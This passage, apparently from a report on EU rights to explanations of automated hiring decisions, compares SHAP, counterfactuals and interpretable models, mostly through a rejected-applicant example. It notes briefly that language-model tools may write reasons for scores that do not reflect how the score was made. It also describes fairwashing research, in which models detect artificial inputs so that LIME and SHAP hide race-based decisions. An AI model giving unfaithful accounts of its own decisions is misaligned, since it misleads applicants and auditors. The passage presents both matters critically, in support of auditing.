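> You asked why we rejected your application for the accounts clerk post on 14 March 2028. Our software gave each application a score, which shows how closely a CV resembles the CVs of people whom recruiters invited to interview in the past. It does not show how well you would do the job. You scored 62, and we rejected everyone who scored below 70. A recruiter confirmed those rejections as a group and did not read your CV. The software used the work history, qualifications and skills in your CV and form. We enclose the data it extracted. Please tell us if anything is wrong. The main reason for your score was a 14-month gap in your employment. When we ran your application again without the gap and changed nothing else, it scored 71, which would have put you on the shortlist. A recruiter who did not take part in the first decision will now read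 your full application and can change the result. Please send us anything you would like the recruiter to consider, including the reason for the gap. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

This letter explains both the tool's role and the recruiter's. It names the data, lets the applicant correct them, and shows what would have changed the outcome. The employer tested that last claim by rerunning the application, which is safer than copying "minus 9" from the screen because that figure may not accurately reflect how the model works. Rerunning the application is possible only if the input and version 4.2.1 still exist. Article 86 sets no time limit for requesting an explanation, which is another reason to keep the logs for more than six months.

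The adequate letter is uncomfortable to send because it discloses that nobody read the CV, which may be a breach of the GDPR. If the gap in the CV was parental leave, the letter also gives the applicant initial evidence for a discrimination claim. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. This is a good reason to have a right to an explanation, but it also gives employers a motive to be vague. Employers that do not want to send such letters should check for these problems before they reject anyone.

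Detailed letters could also teach applicants to game the tool, for instance by hiding employment gaps. That concern is reasonable when a factor predicts performance and is easy to fake, but it is a weak reason for secrecy here because the employer has no evidence that a 14-month gap makes someone a worse accounts clerk.

### What job seekers want to know

The law requires employers to explain a past decision. Job seekers seem to want that explanation as well as help with their next application. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) began with four active job seekers, aged 25 to 41, who described their difficulties and sketched the AI support they would like. They wanted to see how well their CV matched a vacancy, why it received that score, and which skills they lacked. One said the most frustrating part of applying was the lack of meaningful feedback after a rejection, and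 sometimes suspected that a vague message meant the employer had an internal candidate in mind.

They also wanted candour. One had tried ChatGPT and found it too positive most of the time. Another was rejected three times for a manager role and learned only by contacting the hiring manager that the HR recruiter had not realised a senior staff engineer could have experience of managing people. If the first rejection letter had given "insufficient management experience" as the main reason, this person could have corrected the mistake then.

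Bhattacharya and Verbert then built a chatbot in which one AI agent plays a recruiter, another plays a mentor, and a third settles their disagreements. In interviews, 20 job seekers rated it as more useful for taking action, more trustworthy and fairer than conventional hiring methods. Conventional methods often give applicants no reasons at all, so the comparison is not very demanding. Job seekers who feel that a process is fair also may not be able to detect when it isn't. Because the chatbot makes its own assessment of a CV, its advice may be useful without revealing why a particular employer rejected an applicant. An employer that sent its applicants to such a chatbot would still owe them an explanation.

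The study had at most 24 participants, so it cannot show what job seekers in general prefer. Still, what the first four asked for fits the CJEU's suggestion quite well. Knowing what would have changed the result helps applicants contest a decision, and if they lacked a certificate, they also learn what to do next. If the reason was a past employment gap, which they cannot change, the explanation only helps them contest the decision.

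### Stronger rights for platform workers

A separate law, the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and online tutors. It contains what the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency. Most of its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees.

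Take the tutor whose account the platform's software suspends for a month because of low ratings. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the tutor could ask for an explanation and wait. Under Articles 10 and 11 of the Directive:

- A human being, not the software, must decide to suspend the account.
- The platform must give the tutor written reasons, at the latest on the day the suspension takes effect, even if the tutor has not asked.
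- The tutor can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so.
- If the tutor requests a review, the platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the tutor's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

The Directive also requires platforms to disclose in advance the main parameters of their automated systems and how much each one matters, so a tutor would know about the 4.0 threshold before falling below it. For someone who loses a month's income, the deadlines are probably the most valuable part, because even an excellent explanation is of limited use once the suspension has ended.

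Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so the rules are very new even in countries that met the deadline. If a country is late, the tutor generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private platform. The Commission can take the country to court, but that is slow, and in the meantime the tutor would have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

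A warehouse worker whose employer uses similar rating software gets none of these additional rights, because the work does not come through a platform. A warehouse worker usually has a manager to ask, while a courier may only have an app, but this helps justify the difference only if the manager does more than follow the score. In December 2025, the European Parliament called on the Commission to propose a directive for workers in general on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to direct and evaluate staff. The Commission has consulted employers and unions on the subject as part of its plans for a wider law on job quality.

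Extending every platform rule to every employer would be expensive, particularly if an employer had to give written reasons to each of 362 rejected applicants. It would be more sensible to start with dismissals, suspensions and pay cuts, because they are less frequent and the person affected has more to lose. The Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any such directive, and national laws would then take time, so most workers will depend on Article 86 and the GDPR for some years.

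## Methods for explaining a candidate's score

The employer could write the adequate letter only because it knew that the 14-month employment gap had lowered the score. For a neural network, the most widely used post-hoc methods find such reasons by changing parts of the application and recording how this affects the score. These explanations can be useful, but they depend on choices that their readers rarely see.

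### One score or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one person's score, while a global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general, for example by averaging the effect of each feature (an input such as years of experience) over everyone. The provider needs a global explanation for its technical file, because Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic. The CJEU requires an account of the principles actually applied to an applicant's data, so the applicant needs a local explanation.

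An explanation of the whole model can look very different from an explanation of one candidate's score. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants have an employment gap, and it lowers each of their scores by 11 points. Averaged over all 400, the gap lowers scores by only 1.1 points, so a chart of the whole model might rank it near the bottom. It could still be the main reason most of those 40 were rejected. If an employer sent one of them the chart, it would misrepresent how that person's score was reached, even though it describes the model accurately.

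Another way to explain a whole model is to train a surrogate, a simple model that copies the opaque model's decisions as closely as possible. People can understand how the surrogate works, but it may reach the same decisions for different reasons.

### Dividing the points between features

The best-known local method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a formula from game theory. The formula divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference applicant. The share of feature *i*, called its Shapley value, is

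$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* switches to the applicant's value. The fraction in front weights each case so that every order of switching the features counts equally.

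Take a simplified ranking tool with two features, experience (E) and employment gap (G). The reference applicant has four years' experience and no gap, while the rejected applicant has seven years' experience and a gap of 14 months. Four runs of the model are enough. (The figures are new, so the score without the gap differs from the 71 in the letter.)

| Experience | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 66 |
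| Applicant's | Reference | 76 |
| Reference | Applicant's | 58 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 62 |

With two features there are two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(76-66) + \tfrac{1}{2}(62-58) = +7$$

$$\phi_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(58-66) + \tfrac{1}{2}(62-76) = -11$$

The contributions sum to −4, exactly the difference between the applicant's score of 62 and the reference score of 66. The recruiter learns that the applicant's experience raised the score but the gap lowered it by more.

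However, the gap lowers the score by 8 points for someone with four years' experience and by 14 for someone with seven, so the average of −11 is not its effect on either of them. A recruiter might add the 11 points back and conclude that the applicant would have scored 73 without the gap, when the model would have given 76. If the cutoff were 75, the recruiter would wrongly believe that the gap had made no difference to the outcome. This cannot happen with a points sheet that only adds up points, because each feature changes the total by the same amount in any order.

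Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley formula satisfies three conditions together. The contributions must sum to the difference in scores, a missing feature must get a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. It takes four runs for two features and more than a million for 20, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

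### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states how a score would have differed if certain input values had been different and everything else had stayed the same (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). Ideally, it changes those values as little as possible. The second row of the table contains a counterfactual explanation for the applicant, who would have scored 76 without the gap, above the cutoff of 70.

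This explanation is easier to use than a list of contributions because it refers to the decision itself. It also requires no knowledge of the model's internals. But it doesn't show that seven years' experience counted in the applicant's favour, or what other changes might have worked as well.

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and change the result next time. They also argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactuals partly to make up for its absence. The CJEU has since recognised such a right, but suggested satisfying it with much the same kind of explanation.

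Neither method shows why the applicant has an employment gap. If the reason was parental leave, the model may be disadvantaging women even though it has no data on sex or leave, and "employment gap: −11" looks neutral to a recruiter. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore separates features that may stand in for a protected characteristic from genuine qualifications, and changes only the stand-ins. If the gap is treated as a stand-in, changing it raises the applicant's score from 62 to 76, and the applicant passes. The size of a feature's contribution does not reliably show whether the feature changed the decision. A two-point penalty decides the outcome for someone who scores 69, whereas someone who scores 40 would fail even without an 11-point penalty. A person still has to choose which features to treat as stand-ins.

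### Compared with whom?

The Shapley formula is unique only after someone has chosen the reference applicant. The same four scores give very different explanations:

| Reference applicant | Experience | Gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years' experience, no gap | +7 | −11 | −4 |
| Four years' experience, same gap | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Seven years' experience, no gap | 0 | −14 | −14 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. The middle row compares the applicant with people who have the same gap, so the gap cannot explain any difference in their scores. An employer that wanted to leave the gap out of its letter could choose that reference and still truthfully say it had used SHAP.

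*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions and recommends reporting those assumptions with every result. For a hiring tool, that means at least stating who the reference applicant is. "Minus 11" has a definite meaning only when the reference is given, as in "minus 11 compared with a typical applicant who has no gap".

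How important a feature appears in an explanation also depends on how the feature is represented. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and changed only how the explanation represented people's data. In one case, predicting income from US census data, age was the most important feature when they used exact ages but fell to fifth when they grouped ages into 12 ranges. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. A provider could similarly make employment gaps appear less important by reporting "gap under two years" instead of "14 months", and the change would look like routine data cleaning.

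### Features that go together

People who take time out of work usually accumulate less experience, so experience and gaps are related. Suppose the applicant finished training eight years and two months ago, worked for seven years and took 14 months out. If the tool also uses dates, setting the gap to zero and changing nothing else produces a CV with 14 months unaccounted for. The model's training data may contain nothing like it, so the score is less reliable. Filling those months with work instead would also raise experience, so the result would no longer isolate the effect of the gap.

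Developers can avoid impossible CVs by using averages over real applicants. They calculate the model's average score among people who share the applicant's known features, instead of inserting reference values. This creates a different difficulty. For example, a model might use only the gap, giving 76 to people without one and 62 to people with one. Half of the applicants are women, half of the women have a gap, and none of the men do. The average score is 72.5, so the explanation for a woman with a gap must account for −10.5 points.

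If the method fills in missing features at random from the applicant pool, it assigns all −10.5 points to the gap and none to sex, which correctly reflects what the model uses. If it uses the averages for similar people, it assigns −8.75 to the gap and −1.75 to sex, because women in this pool score 69 on average. The second result is misleading about the mechanism, since sex is not an input to the model, but it may alert someone to possible discrimination.

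Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using averages for similar people, but several of their shortcuts for calculating it assume that features are unrelated (for example, that a candidate's sex has no connection to career gaps). *GRANITE* (2026) confirms that related features alone can make explanations disagree, even when a model only adds up its inputs. An employer that receives a SHAP chart from its supplier should therefore ask which version of SHAP produced it.

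### When methods disagree

LIME, the other widely used local method, creates many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They may differ from the Shapley values, and the developer has to decide how similar a copy must be to count as close.

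Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They were concerned when methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed on whether a feature helped or hurt. Different numbers alone did not bother them, because they considered the numbers incomparable across methods. One of the measures from the interviews is the share of top features two explanations have in common, so if two lists of five share three features, their agreement is 0.6.

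Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A recruiter with less training is unlikely to do better.

Explanation methods can still disagree about the same prediction. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) explained one diabetes prediction with four methods. Body mass index counted towards diabetes according to LIME and against it according to SHAP. The equivalent in hiring would be an employment gap that lowered an applicant's score according to one method and raised it according to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines a related case, in which different models make the same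 predictions but receive different SHAP explanations. A software update could therefore change the reasons given to applicants without changing any shortlist.

Researchers increasingly treat disagreement between explanation methods as information, as does *XALIGN* (2026), which presents software for comparing explanations. In the worked example, the difference between −8 and −14 shows that experience and gaps interact, which a developer would want to know. The disagreement is less reassuring for an applicant, who gets one explanation and cannot know that another method would have given a different one.

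### Explanations made to look innocent

The errors described so far are unintentional, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest provider can deliberately produce far more misleading explanations. They built models that decided purely on race or sex, then hid this from both methods.

The trick works because many of the altered copies don't resemble a real person's data, much like a CV with 14 missing months. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such copies. Their model discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless decoy feature when it received a copy. Because LIME and SHAP learn mostly from copies, they described the harmless behaviour. On US criminal justice data, a single decoy replaced race as the top feature in every LIME explanation and in 84% of SHAP explanations. SHAP was harder to fool with two decoys, but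 race was still not the top feature in 67% of cases.

Researchers call this kind of deception fairwashing. The term dates from 2019, when Aïvodji and colleagues studied surrogates that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look fair themselves. According to the 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, later work proved that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

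*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack in ten experiments on credit and criminal justice models and found that it still works. In nine of them, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive feature as most important in at most 5% of explanations. In the tenth, they still ranked the decoy first more often than the sensitive feature.

The paper's own method identified the feature the model used in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment. It learns from real cases and the model's past decisions how much each feature should change one's guess about the decision. Because the method creates no artificial people, an attack that relies on detecting them has none to detect. But a feature can help predict a decision without having caused it, so the method could also wrongly identify a feature that the model ignores. The attack used in the experiments also wasn't designed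 to fool this method.

A software firm would have to build such a deception on purpose, and the Act's documentation duties would make that risky. Choosing a convenient counterfactual is much easier and requires no tampering with the model. Suppose the applicant would have passed either without the parental leave gap or with two more years' experience and a bookkeeping certificate. The employer could truthfully mention only the second option in the letter, and the applicant might spend two years following that advice without suspecting that the leave had been the problem.

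Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking. They simulated a provider that claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, marital status or family relationship. Even with the provider's code, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but found evidence of cherry-picking in eight of the first 100.

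Detection gets harder when the search for counterfactuals is partly random, as it often is. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one with the ban on sensitive features and one without. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so the dishonest provider looked better than the honest one. They conclude that catching selective explanations afterwards is mostly hopeless and the procedure should be fixed in advance. For hiring, a sensible rule would be to report the smallest change that reaches the cutoff, plus any single change that reaches it by altering a feature that may stand in for a protected characteristic.

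### Measuring faithfulness

If explanations can be wrong, employers need a way to measure how wrong. Checking that SHAP's contributions add up is not enough, because contributions of +20 and −24 would also sum to −4. Hwang and colleagues point out that both of their explanations were consistent with the model's prediction, although one ranked age first and the other ranked it fifth.

One way to test explanations is to compare them with how the model works, but anyone who knows that hardly needs an explanation method. Another is to change the features that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. This test relies on the same artificial copies as LIME and SHAP, so it is vulnerable to the same deception.

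Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that uses only real cases. If the explanation for a rejected applicant gives an employment gap as the main feature, the test finds the applicants with the most similar gaps, ignoring everything else about them. If the model mostly rejected those applicants too, the gap predicts its decision well and the explanation passes. The faithfulness score is the share of applicants whose explanations pass.

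AXE was tested on ten models built to make LIME or SHAP give misleading explanations. Two tests based on changing features gave the wrong result in half of their comparisons between the true explanation and a decoy, while AXE always ranked the true one higher. This is encouraging, but the task was simple, because each model relied on a single feature and each explanation named only one. A hiring model may use dozens. AXE also scores features by how well they predict the decision, so if every candidate with an employment gap also lacked a certificate, it could not show which of the two had lowered the scores.

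The AI Act sets no minimum for faithfulness, but a provider could still report a faithfulness score in the instructions for use, together with the test that produced it. That would be more useful to an employer than a promise that the tool is "explainable".

### Who should use which method

SHAP is most useful to developers, who can run the model as often as they like, try several reference applicants, and investigate disagreements between explanation methods. If they find that employment gaps lower experienced applicants' scores by 14 points, they can look into why before the tool rejects anyone.

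The recruiter needs something quicker. A short list of contributions is reasonable if it names the reference applicant, but it should come with a button that reruns the score after the recruiter changes one item. The rerun would show 76 and prevent the mistaken 73. Experiments with people are needed to test whether recruiters understand such displays or act on them. Some tools built on language models also write reasons for their scores, and that text needs separate scrutiny because it may not describe how the score was produced.

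Counterfactuals are the best starting point for explaining a score to the applicant. It is preferable to offer several, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, because the smallest change is not always the most helpful. The letter should also name the features that counted in the applicant's favour, which a counterfactual omits. An applicant who knows that seven years' experience raised the score and an employment gap lowered it can focus a challenge on the gap.

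An auditor should not accept any of these explanations from the provider as evidence that a tool is fair. The auditor needs to run new cases as well as examine the logged records. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the Act as giving authorities access to test data and outputs, but not always letting them submit new inputs. Auditors who cannot submit new inputs often train an imitation of the hidden model and explain the imitation. When the *Rule of Thumb* team tried this with Amazon's product rankings, imitations with nearly the same accuracy gave different explanations. A company could therefore dispute any finding by pointing to another imitation.

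Methods that use only past decisions avoid this problem, and they can include information that the model never received. Rawal and colleagues added race, gender and political orientation to the data from a CV filter for IT jobs, and found that these had negligible importance for that set of CVs. An auditor who knew which applicants had taken parental leave could likewise add that information and check whether leave predicts rejection, even though the ranking tool records only an employment gap.

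## Interpretable models and opaque ones compared

An employer needs SHAP or counterfactuals only if nobody can read the model. A provider could avoid most of the problems with these methods by building a ranking tool whose structure already explains the score. On data in columns, such as years of experience, readable models often predict almost as well as complex ones, and sometimes just as well, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Complex models have a clearer advantage with CV text and interviews, but there is little evidence that they lead to better hires.

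### Scorecards, trees and curves

A scorecard is a points sheet like the one described earlier. The invented version below gives the rejected applicant the familiar 62.

| Item | Points available | This applicant | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 30 | | 30 |
| Relevant experience | 3 a year, up to 10 years | 7 years | 21 |
| Bookkeeping certificate | 15 | None | 0 |
| Accounting software | 10 each, up to two packages | Two | 20 |
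| Employment gap over 12 months | −9 | 14 months | −9 |
| Total | | | 62 |

A recruiter can see that the applicant would have scored 71 without the gap or 77 with a certificate, both above the cutoff of 70. Algorithms can now learn a short list of whole-number points from data, so nobody has to guess them.

A shallow decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Does the applicant have a certificate? If not, do they have at least five years' experience? If so, is there a gap in employment of more than 12 months? Each route ends in a "leaf" that contains the prediction. Trees handle combinations of factors well, so a gap can count against experienced applicants only. But their cutoffs are abrupt, so someone with four years and 11 months' experience may end up in a different leaf from someone with five years. Trees are also readable only when small. Random forests and boosted trees,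 which are popular for tabular data, combine so many trees that nobody can follow how they reach a prediction.

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the fixed points with curves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability that a recruiter would invite the applicant, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Each *x* is a feature, each *f* is a curve learned from data, and β₀ is a starting value. An invented curve for years of experience might pass through these points:

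| Years of experience | 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | −1.2 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The curve rises most over the first three years of experience, rises more slowly over the next four, stays about level from seven to 15 years, and then falls. An applicant with 25 years' experience therefore gets less credit than one with seven. An HR manager who saw this would probably ask whether the tool was penalising older applicants. The provider could then keep the curve level after year 15 and retest the model. A neural network could contain the same penalty, but someone would have to think of testing for it to find it.

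If the gap contributes −0.6 and the applicant's starting value and other contributions add up to −0.1, the total is −0.7 and the predicted probability is 33%, compared with 48% without the gap. If the model has no terms for combinations of features, the −0.6 doesn't depend on the choice of reference applicant or the order in which the features are switched.

Many GAMs add such terms, for instance to lower experienced applicants' scores more for an employment gap. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these two-feature surfaces are often so irregular that users can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against their knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a simple shape, and it predicted about as well as standard GAMs on six datasets. A provider that calls its tool a GAM should therefore still have to show the employer the curves.

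### The case for readable models only

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and one that matched less than perfectly would sometimes be wrong.

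Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Interpreting the experience curve could lead to a similar correction. Its fall after year 15 might come from software that cuts off long CVs, and fixing that would improve the predictions.

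Opaque models also make it harder for recruiters to correct a score using facts the software lacks. If a recruiter learns that the gap was parental leave, the scorecard shows that nine points should be restored. A neural network doesn't provide that figure, and a post-hoc estimate of it may be unreliable.

Complicated models can also be more prone to input errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A three-rule model based only on age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS.

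Rudin gives a commercial reason why some vendors don't sell readable models, even when they are this good. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could do the calculation themselves. For example, anyone who had seen the scorecard above could copy it into a spreadsheet.

### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Researchers have since tried to explain why a readable model is often available. They call the set of models that predict about as well as the best one the Rashomon set. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that this set is often large when outcomes are noisy, as they are in lending or parole decisions, and that a large set is likely to include simple models.

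The second step concerns several good complex models that differ clearly from each other. If each has a simple model close enough to it to be good as well, those simple models must also be different, because the complex ones are far apart. The more room there is for different good models, the more simple ones the set must contain.

The case for interpretable models depends on the assumption that a simple model can perform about as well as an opaque one, which seems reasonable for a few dozen columns of data but much less so for raw text. Even when the assumption holds, it can be difficult to confirm. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) acknowledges that proving whether a particular set of models contains an interpretable one is generally hard, so the practical test is to try to build one.

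Rudin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a comparison of seven methods for predicting loan defaults from 23 features of credit histories. Accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. A readable additive model was the most accurate, while an eight-layer neural network reached 72.2% and a single decision tree with seven leaves about 72%. The results varied by around two percentage points between test samples, so the ranking is unreliable. FICO, a US credit-scoring company, had released the data for a competition to explain opaque models. The competition's organisers thought that accurate readable models did not exist.

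The finding was already known in credit scoring. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes how the credit-scoring specialist Hoadley found that all models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample.

Equally accurate models can treat individuals differently. On the FICO data, scrambling one important variable increased the prediction loss of boosted trees by 18% but that of the additive model by only 1%. Two equally accurate ranking tools might therefore shortlist different people. A provider can search the near-equal models for one with a smaller gap between women and men. If an equally accurate model did not disadvantage women, an employer would struggle to use the common defence that a model that did was necessary.

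### The case for opaque models

Much of the information in a job application is unstructured. A scorecard can count years of experience, but it can treat "ran the month-end close for three subsidiaries" as strong evidence for an accounts post only if someone has created a field for it. It also cannot match two different wordings of the same skill, and spoken answers are even harder to score. Modern language models can handle all of this, but they are opaque.

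Some defenders of opaque tools compare them with human recruiters instead of with scorecards. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination by an algorithm can be easier to detect than discrimination by people, if the law ensures that investigators can examine the algorithm and its data. An investigator can submit the same application to an algorithm many times, changing one detail each time. Recruiters would notice the repetition, and they may not know the reasons for their own decisions.

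There is also evidence that human discretion can make hiring worse. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode an algorithm's recommendations hired people who performed worse.

These are good arguments for using a validated tool, but not specifically for an opaque one. An investigator can rerun a scorecard just as often, and a scorecard might also outperform a manager's hunches. The case for an opaque model therefore depends on how much better it predicts than a scorecard.

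*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a stronger ethical view from a parallel debate in medicine, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The comparison with hiring is imperfect, because a patient benefits from a more accurate diagnosis, whereas the employer gets most of the benefit from a more accurate shortlist. However, a more accurate shortlist also benefits good applicants whom a cruder tool would reject.

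### Tabular data

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. One type was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used kind of GAM. The table gives some results for tuned models, measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

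| Prediction task | Linear model | Additive model (EBM) | Boosted trees (LightGBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| Credit risk | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 |

The additive model ties with boosted trees or comes close on the first three tasks. On the fourth, it puts 1.4% of pairs in the wrong order, nearly three times the 0.5% for boosted trees. The plain linear model does badly on two of the four tasks, so a provider that tested only a linear model would overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

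Erickson and colleagues rank models across all the datasets with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Boosted trees scored 1,450, the additive model 1,236 and the linear model 882. At those ratings, boosted trees should beat the additive model on about 77% of datasets. That is a real disadvantage for the additive model, but Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win, so a lead of 0.002 counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

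Opaque models have improved considerably since then. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the company Prior Labs, describes a model trained on huge numbers of artificial tables that can make predictions from a new table without separate training. It leads LightGBM by more than 400 Elo points on TabArena's classification tasks, which implies an expected win rate above 91%. The company keeps the workings of its strongest version secret.

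Studies of single problems also find that interpretable models can be less accurate. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), an interpretable hospital score reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for boosted trees. Calling the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a "myth" is therefore too strong if it means that the trade-off never occurs. On ordinary tabular applicant data, a good additive model will probably lose little or no accuracy, but the provider has to measure this on its own data.

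It should also try more than one interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that no classification method was consistently the best. Predicting whether a recruiter would invite someone is a classification task.

### Matching CVs to jobs

The comparison is much harder for text. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 representative works on recruitment AI, from early recommendation systems to agents that search for candidates. It does not pool their results, because the tasks, candidate pools and outcomes were too different.

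Many matching models learn from clicks, applications or recruiters' responses. Zhao and Wei point out that such data mix up whether someone was qualified, whether either side was interested, and whether the recruiter saw the profile. If an excellent candidate appeared on page nine of the results and nobody clicked, the data may record a poor match. A complex model that predicts clicks better has learned more about the platform's past behaviour, including its old ranking. Zhao and Wei therefore treat a better score on private historical data as evidence that a model predicts those data better, not as proof of better hiring.

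Complex models very likely do match text better than keyword counts. How much that improves the eventual hires is unknown.

### The "Better Together" trials

The best experimental evidence on AI interviews comes from Aka and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with micro1, which sells the AI interviewer. A large language model conducts a 30- to 40-minute video interview and rates each required skill as "not familiar", "junior", "mid-level" or "senior". Recruiters receive the ratings, recording and transcript.

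The first trial involved 1,108 applicants for four kinds of junior technical job, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Recruiters saw, at random, either the interview report or only the usual CV information. They shortlisted 140 people, and hiring managers interviewed them without knowing which group they came from. With no-shows counted as failures, 28.6% of those shortlisted from CV information alone passed. The report raised the pass rate by 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5.

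The second trial tested the whole hiring process for one junior developer job. Of 34,493 applicants, 70% were assigned to the AI interview and the rest to ordinary CV screening. Only a quarter of those invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and 19 of the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 12 of the other group. The difference is 20 percentage points, but that is only seven people, and with a standard error of 11.8 points the true effect could be close to zero. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raised the estimate to 26.2 points.

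The first trial is more convincing because both groups of recruiters chose from similar applicants. In the second, the people who finished a long interview may also have been more motivated. Neither trial measured how well anyone did the job.

The trials do not show that opaque models are better, because the two methods they compared used different information. The CV score was based on keywords and bunched near its maximum, so it could hardly separate the best applicants. The interview tested what applicants had claimed. About 21% of those who completed it in the second trial had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "not familiar". A structured interview by a human might have found much the same, though at far greater cost with thousands of applicants.

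The final step in the second trial was also quite easy to understand. After an opaque part of the software turned speech into ratings, the software used a simple rule to label applicants. An applicant was labelled a pass if they had at least a mid-level rating on all three technical skills and on soft skills, at least two years' experience, and a score of at least 70% on the check for cheating. Recruiters could see the label but did not have to follow it.

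The ratings referred to named skills, so a person could check them. An independent developer reviewed 60 transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings and matched the AI on 96.1% of 180 judgements about whether the applicant had shown a skill. The AI had been more generous in all seven disagreements.

Aka and colleagues estimate that each hour saved for recruiters took about 53 hours of applicants' time. The applicants who gained the most in rank from the AI interview were 24.2 years old on average, compared with 27.0 for those who gained the least or lost rank. An employer would need to examine this age difference before adopting the tool.

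### Accurate at predicting what?

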